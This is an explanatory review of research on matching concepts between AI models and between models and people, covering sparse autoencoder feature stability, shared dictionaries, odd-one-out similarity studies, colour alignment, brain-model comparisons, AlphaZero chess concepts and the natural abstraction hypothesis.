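Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder trained on its activations had features for only about 60% of them. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If researchers compare two models through their autoencoders, a rare concept can be missing from the comparison even though both models have it.

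Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts but also produce more chance matches. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features to traits people had marked in photographs. None of the four images retrieved for purple underparts, a rare trait in birds, showed that trait. Matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained autoencoders, so the researchers subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's.

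### The same model and data, but different features

Before matching features between two models, it helps to know how well features match between two autoencoders trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect the features and the directions that reconstruct them. The runs shared 42% of features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

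Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of foreign words. The rarest features appeared in only one run and the most frequent in all nine, but many of the features found in only one run were active more often than typical shared features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They reach an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. They too found that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is. An average of 0.80 can still include a large unstable minority. It would result, for example, if 70% of features matched at 0.95 and 30% at 0.45.

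In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Training on more tokens, up to 10 billion, reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

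This supports a link between frequency and stability, but it provides little evidence about concepts as rare as "ocelot". A feature active on 0.18% of tokens turns up about once in 550 tokens, thousands of times more often than "ocelot" in the earlier example. The unstable features also tended to respond to letter sequences, capitals or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even though four times as many were removed.

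Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same part of the space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because an autoencoder can describe a plane with many different sets of directions. For concepts of this kind, researchers may be able to match a region between two models but not individual features.

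A fluent explanation does not guarantee that a feature is real. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with high-scoring explanations, but few of those features reappeared in other runs. Retraining the autoencoder with new seeds is therefore a useful check before matching a feature to another model or giving it a human label.

### One dictionary for several models

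A dictionary trained on several models at once, like the one used to transfer a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, needs no matching afterwards. This approach uses known pairs throughout, because the models have to process the same inputs during training.

A crosscoder has a separate encoder for each model and adds the encoders' outputs into a single list of feature strengths. Each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's state from this list. A universal sparse autoencoder instead encodes the state of one randomly chosen model at each training step and tries to reconstruct the states of all the models from that one code.

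In both designs, feature 500 has a direction in every model, but that doesn't mean every model has the same concept. Suppose one model distinguishes ocelots and another has only a general concept of wild cats. The first model's encoder can activate an ocelot feature in the shared list, and the second model's decoder can map that feature to the second model's wild-cat direction. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly criticizes such methods for aligning only the numbering of concepts while each model keeps its own version of each concept.

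*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares jointly trained features with those of autoencoders trained separately on three vision models. The share of features with a counterpart above a cosine similarity of 0.5 was 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, well above the result for random directions. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model also disagree on many features, so joint training may not explain all of the mismatch. To tell how much it changed the features, we would need the overlap between two such autoencoders at the same cutoff.

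### Comparing models concept by concept

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two goals that earlier work had often treated as one. Let $E_A$ and $D_A$ be the encoder and decoder for model A, $E_B$ and $D_B$ those for model B, and $a$ and $b$ the two models' internal states for the same input. The goals are

$$\text{translation: } D_B(E_A(a))=b,\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_A(a)=E_B(b)$$

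Translation means A's features are enough to reconstruct B's state. Concept consistency means features with the same numbers are active in both models, with the same strengths. Each goal also has a weaker version that needs no pairs and only requires the overall distributions to match.

If the autoencoders reconstruct every state perfectly and no two codes give the same state, each goal implies the other. If $E_A(a)=E_B(b)$, applying $D_B$ to both sides gives $D_B(E_A(a))=b$. Conversely, if $D_B(E_A(a))=b$, then $D_B(E_A(a))=D_B(E_B(b))$, so the two codes must be equal. Real sparse autoencoders have more features than dimensions, so different codes can give the same state, and the second implication can fail.

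The team tested this on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Higher scores are better, and they partly measure whether features learned on one model can be used to detect or remove a concept in another.

| Training | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With the translation goal | 0.728 | 0.217 |
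| With the consistency goal | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| With both goals, all pairs known | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Matching distributions, no pairs | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both goals and distributions, 1% of pairs known | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, outputs added | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

The last two rows are the best evidence on whether joint training finds common concepts or forces them. The crosscoder's concept consistency disappeared when each encoder was used alone, so adding the encoders' outputs had created the apparent agreement. The models may still have concepts in common, because encoders trained with both goals and 1% of the pairs agreed without having their outputs added. Training had rewarded that agreement, but in a separate experiment with artificial data, where the team knew which factors were shared,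 the translation goal recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones.

People also recognised the better matches more often. Participants saw the images that most activated a feature in one model, then chose between two sets of images from another model. Their odds of choosing the right set were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features with poor ones. For example, if they were right 60% of the time for features with poor scores, they would be right about 69% of the time for features with good scores.

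However, random pairs may anchor rare concepts poorly. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so 1% is about 13,000 pairs. A category with 1,300 photographs would contribute around 13 of them. A concept that appears in only 20 photographs would have an 82% chance of contributing none. Researchers who can use only a few pairs could choose some of them to cover rare concepts.

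## Matching model concepts to human judgements, brain activity and words

Researchers can't train a person alongside a model to learn a shared dictionary, as they can with two networks. To match a model's concepts to human ones, they have to work with what they can record from people, mainly similarity judgements, brain activity and the words people use.

### What people and models notice about objects

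The 1,854 objects in the THINGS database can form 1.06 billion triplets for the odd-one-out task, and people have judged about 4.7 million of them (0.44%). Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same triplets to two models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-3.5 received the names and definitions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

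The anchors are the objects, which are the same for people and models. The team didn't fit a map between the two sides. It derived a set of dimensions for each and then looked for pairs of dimensions that agree. Every object $i$ gets a list $x_i$ of 66 numbers, none of them negative and most close to zero, chosen to predict the answers. The probability that $i$ and $j$ go together, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

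$$p(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Since no number is negative, dimensions can't cancel one another, and most of them have a simple meaning, such as being food. In an invented example with two dimensions, "animal" and "red", a ladybird is $(1,1)$, a frog $(1,0)$ and a strawberry $(0,1)$. The formula gives the frog and the strawberry a 42% chance each of being the odd one out. Without the "red" dimension, the strawberry's chance rises to 58% and the frog's falls to 21%.

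People's choices produced dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular and spherical shapes, but GPT-3.5's choices did not. Gemini's produced some of the shape dimensions but none of the colour ones. Both models also divided categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for things like headwear and livestock. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. At that level, one dimension accounts for just 4% of the variation in the other, which is too little to call them the same concept.

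An image classifier differed from people in the opposite way. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) computed odd-one-out choices from the internal states of VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two experts then rated each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They judged that most human dimensions were about meaning, while most of VGG-16's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias. Both studies used the same human judgements, so people seem to rely on appearance more than GPT-3.5 does and less than VGG-16 does.

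Some of VGG-16's dimensions looked like good matches for human ones, including one that seemed to stand for animals. Mahner and colleagues checked such labels by highlighting the parts of a photograph that drove a dimension, by generating images that maximised it, and by altering colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three checks largely supported the labels. The researchers found a mismatch only when they compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart, photograph by photograph. Some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high.

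A model's answers can also match human judgements more closely than its internal states do. Du and colleagues found that similarities derived from the answers of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, correlated with human ones at 0.70, but distances between its internal image vectors correlated at only 0.42. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part had added anything, which may explain much of the gap. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

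The measured match also depends on how the model is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in similarities derived from human choices, while its direct ratings of pairs of items accounted for 14%. A researcher who had used only the ratings would have concluded that the model lacked most of the human structure.

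### Stretching a model's space to fit human choices

Human choices can also serve to fit a map. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from the vector $x_i$ that a vision model computes for each THINGS photograph. They looked for a matrix $W$ and a shift $b$ that make the similarities

$$S'_{ij}=(Wx_i+b)\cdot(Wx_j+b)$$

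predict what people choose, including how often people disagree. A penalty kept $W$ close to a uniform change of scale, so that the map would not break up the model's own neighbourhoods.

A rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so it can't alter any predicted choice. Any improvement must come from stretching or shifting the space, and the size of the improvement indicates how much the model's space differs in shape from the human one. After the adjustment, the model agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, out of a maximum of about 67% set by disagreement among people.

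The team then used the adjusted model to label many new triplets and retrained other vision models on them. To see where models and people disagree, it collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplets. The table shows agreement with the majority answer. Guessing would score 33%.

| Triplets test | One person with the others | Models before retraining | Models after retraining |
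|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between broad categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundaries between categories | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before retraining, the models were good at category boundaries and bad at broad relations. An ordinary image classifier scored lowest on broad relations. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training penalises a classifier for confusing lizards with leaves, but not for placing lizards closer to leaves than to dogs. This pattern resembles the finding that networks match each other better on which items are neighbours than on the distances between items.

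Retraining raised the scores for broad relations above those of individual people, which is possible because a model can learn to match the majority view more closely than a single person does. The scores before retraining are the relevant ones for judging whether vision models arrive at human concepts on their own, because the retrained models learned from human choices.

Bigger models don't seem to solve the problem. In Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), *Human alignment of neural network representations*, a vision model's size and design had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This fits the prediction that alignment depends on how similar the data and objectives are. The networks also represented some subjects, such as food and animals, better than royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne belong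 together because of what people do with them, which is hard to learn from their appearance.

### Colours matched without their names

All these comparisons assume that the researcher knows which items correspond. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They showed pairs drawn from 93 colours to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated how different the two colours in each pair looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their numerical web colour codes.

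Let $D_{ij}$ be the human rating for colours $i$ and $j$, and $D'_{kl}$ the model's rating for colours $k$ and $l$. The program looks for weights $\Gamma_{ik}$, which express how strongly it assigns human colour $i$ to model colour $k$, that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

When the matching pairs orange with orange and pink with pink, the corresponding term is small only if people and the model agree on how different orange is from pink. The researchers use the colour names only at the end, to check the matches. The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision. RGB and LAB are standard formulas for computing colour differences.

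| Compared system | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations with human ratings, yet the program matched almost every colour for GPT-4 and only 4 of 93 for LAB. A correlation with human ratings is therefore poor evidence that individual concepts correspond. LAB's low count doesn't mean that it misrepresents the other 89 colours, because an unsupervised search can fail even if a usable map exists, as with English and Finnish.

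GPT-4's result is strong evidence that it learned in detail from its training how people see colour. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 represents colour internally as people do, because the researchers prompted it for ratings and had no access to its internal states. GPT-4 may have learned what people say about colours without organising its own processing in the same way.

Other perceptual properties matched less well. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people picked the same odd one out in 47% of triplets of materials, where guessing would give 33%. Translucent materials were close together for people but far apart for the model. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human ratings of about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text reproduced the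 human pattern for properties that don't depend on the senses or on movement, but not for those that do.

### From one brain to another, and from a model to a brain

Brain recordings don't depend on how a researcher words a question. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used fMRI scans of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of which nobody else in the study saw. Each person saw each photograph up to three times. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each person to turn brain activity into a vector of 128 numbers that stays the same when the photograph is repeated. They then used mini-vec2vec, which needs no known pairs, to find a rotation from each person's space to every other person's.

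The test used 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the program had to find another person's response to the same photograph. The table shows how often it ranked the correct response first. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time.

| Map | Known pairs used in fitting | Right photograph first |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person, rotation | None | 78% |
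| Person to person, all eight rotated into one space | None | 82% |
| Person to person, rotation | Up to 485 | 88% |
| Person to person, ridge regression | Up to 485 | 89% |
| Best vision model to person, rotation | Thousands | 29% |
| Best vision model to person, ridge regression | Thousands | 51% |
| Small language model given captions, ridge regression | Thousands | 11% |

Between two people, a rotation did as well as ridge regression, a more flexible linear map. Between a vision model and a person, ridge regression did much better than the rotation, so their spaces differ in shape as well as orientation. Part of this difference may be technical, because the model's vectors contain details of a photograph that the scan doesn't pick up, and ridge regression can discard them more easily than a rotation can.

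Matching two people is the easy case, closer to aligning English with English than English with Finnish. They have the same kind of eyes and looked at photographs from the same collection. All eight encoders also had the same design and training objective, which the team acknowledges may have contributed to the match. The result therefore gives little evidence about how well a model's concepts would match a person's. It does show that brain scans contain enough stable structure for unsupervised alignment, which was far from obvious given how noisy they are.

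Studies of language models and brains usually fit a different kind of map, one that predicts the brain's response from the model's internal states. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which give a person and a model the same text, speech or film and fit a linear map of this kind. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so many of these maps use the model's states for what the person heard or read two to eight seconds earlier. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is called the brain score.

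A high brain score shows that the model's states contain information about the brain's response. The model and the brain need not be organised alike, because the linear map can pick out a few useful directions and discard the rest. A model with more dimensions also gives the map more directions to choose from. Several of the studies found that larger language models predict brain activity better. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. CKA can also be higher for wider networks, even when they have nothing in common.

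López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support convergence between models and brains, though model size and accuracy at predicting text don't fully explain it. In one of the studies, a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If convergence came from models representing the world better and better, training on more text should have improved the match more.

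### A concept that people have no word for

When people have no word for a model's concept, the nearest human label names something close to it, as with lexical gaps between languages. VGG-16's "animal" dimension may be an example. English has no word for what animals, cages and mesh had in common for that network, so "animal" was the closest label available.

Chess offers a chance to find out whether people can learn a concept of this kind. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without any human games and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal states for directions that correspond to plans, meaning deliberate series of moves. For each concept they solved

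$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to the concept's constraints}$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, so the direction contains little that is irrelevant to the concept. The constraints come from positions in AlphaZero's games and from the lines of play it searches before moving.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the directions they found. They kept a direction only if it helped another AI agent, which had no prior knowledge of the concept, to solve a task. The direction also had to carry information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For this second test, the researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, which had trained only on games it played against itself, so human players may have a concept even if their games don't use its direction in that network.

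In the final test, four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best move in positions that illustrate a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried further positions. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying the examples, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

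Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. Still, the study is the best evidence that a model can have a useful concept that experts lack but can learn. It did not name the concepts and relied on the champions' ability to generalise from examples. Most people who need to understand an AI system will not have comparable expertise.

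Hewitt and colleagues want to give such concepts names. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector. For human concepts, they used examples of preferred responses to train one word for a required length and another for variety. Putting these words in a prompt changed the length and variety of the model's answers. For a machine concept, they trained a word for what the model itself treats as a good response. People can use this word in prompts and study what the model writes.

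Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word has advantages over a long description in ordinary English. People would find it hard to talk about buildings if they had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and a word can combine with others, as in "houseboat". They add that a useful new word has to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be used often, and that the learner has to be able to grasp the concept.

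The model can use the new word as soon as training ends, because the vector determines what the word does. A new word also avoids the mistake of calling the concept "animal". But a person has to infer the word's meaning from examples, and any set of examples fits several meanings, as in Quine's story of the linguist and the rabbit.

### Does the world supply the same concepts to everyone?

The opposing view is that cases like these are exceptions, because the world has natural divisions and any capable learner will find most of them. AI alignment researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis, a term associated with John Wentworth. The usual example is a gas. Nobody can track the motion of all its molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict almost everything the gas does to its surroundings. A person or machine with limited memory would therefore benefit from learning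 the concept of temperature. If the concepts of trees and dogs are useful in the same way, human and machine concepts should largely coincide.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects evidence of common structure, including the study by Du and colleagues, from children's learning, brain recordings, the perception of smells and models that combine images with text. But GPT-3.5 may have a dimension for food only because people write about food as a category in the text it learned from.

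Systems that learned without human descriptions provide a better test. Earlier research found correlates of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess engines. AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, also encodes human-like chess concepts. DINOv2, a vision model that learned from photographs without labels, agreed with people about broad categories in 57% of triplets, while the classifier trained on human labels scored 36%. DINOv2 also gave the highest accuracy of the four models that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues mapped onto brain activity with ridge regression. But people chose what to photograph, so even vision models trained without labels aren't fully independent of human influence.

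Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the related position that the remaining gap will close by itself as models grow. Models still respond to changes that mean nothing to people, such as one irrelevant word in a prompt, and systems that surpass people will have concepts that people don't yet have. Even if the second reason is correct, the hypothesis of natural divisions could still be right about which concepts are worth having, with existing human vocabulary covering only some of them. A chess plan that grandmasters can learn and use may be as natural as temperature, which people also had to discover.

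The distinctions a learner can find also depend on what it can observe, and models trained only on text do worst on the properties that people know through seeing, touching and moving. The evidence so far suggests that models and people share a core of categories like animals, food and vehicles, but differ on how things look and feel and on objects defined by their role in human life.

### Concepts before values

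Rane and colleagues think this disagreement matters because people want AI systems to act on human values, and they argue that values can't be aligned until concepts are. For example, a young child may believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because the child has no concept of volume. Rane and colleagues also cite a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the car's lack of a concept for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

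The argument is convincing for concepts that an instruction depends on directly, but it is less clear that agreement on concepts has to come before agreement on values in general. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that people have different notions of love and democracy and sort out such differences by talking. People often discover that they mean different things by "fair" only when they disagree about what to do, so agreement on concepts and agreement on values may have to develop together. Sharing a concept is also not enough to ensure shared values, since a model could understand exactly what people mean by deception and still deceive them.

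Rane and colleagues propose the demanding goal that talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person. They expect this to require both good initial concepts and interaction, since people constantly adjust to each other's use of words. The studies of judgements and brain activity don't test this adjustment, because they compare one set of human responses with one set of model responses to a fixed set of items.

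### The people behind the data

Rane and colleagues ask whose values an AI system should follow, and the same question arises for concepts. The people who judged the THINGS triplets were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all right-handed and with normal or corrected vision. Du and colleagues describe them as English speakers who are comfortable with technology, and note that this may limit how far the results generalise. Each worker judged an average of about 380 of the more than a billion possible triplets. The 66 human dimensions therefore describe the whole group, and nobody knows whether any single person has all of them.

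The other samples are smaller or just as narrow. Twelve people from one laboratory, aged 25 to 35, named the dimensions of VGG-16. The participants in the colour study came from an English-speaking region. Kawakita and colleagues point out that GPT-4 presumably also learned mostly from English, so a common language may have contributed to its 85 matches. They cite a study of Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, as evidence that language affects how people tell colours apart. The brain-to-brain maps connect eight people. The language studies in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues rely heavily on English material such as radio stories and *Harry Potter*, with a few exceptions such as a Japanese film.

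Even everyday words aligned unevenly across the 41 languages that Thompson and colleagues compared, and they aligned better between cultures with more customs in common. A model that matches the THINGS judgements perfectly might therefore match Hindi or Yoruba speakers less well. Researchers could measure this by repeating the odd-one-out task with the same photographs in other languages and fitting a separate map for each group. If the maps differed, researchers would need to say whose concepts they mean by "human concepts". The colour study already found a difference between groups of people. Its method matched 85 colours between GPT-4 and people with typical vision, but only 7 between people with typical vision and people with red-green colour blindness.
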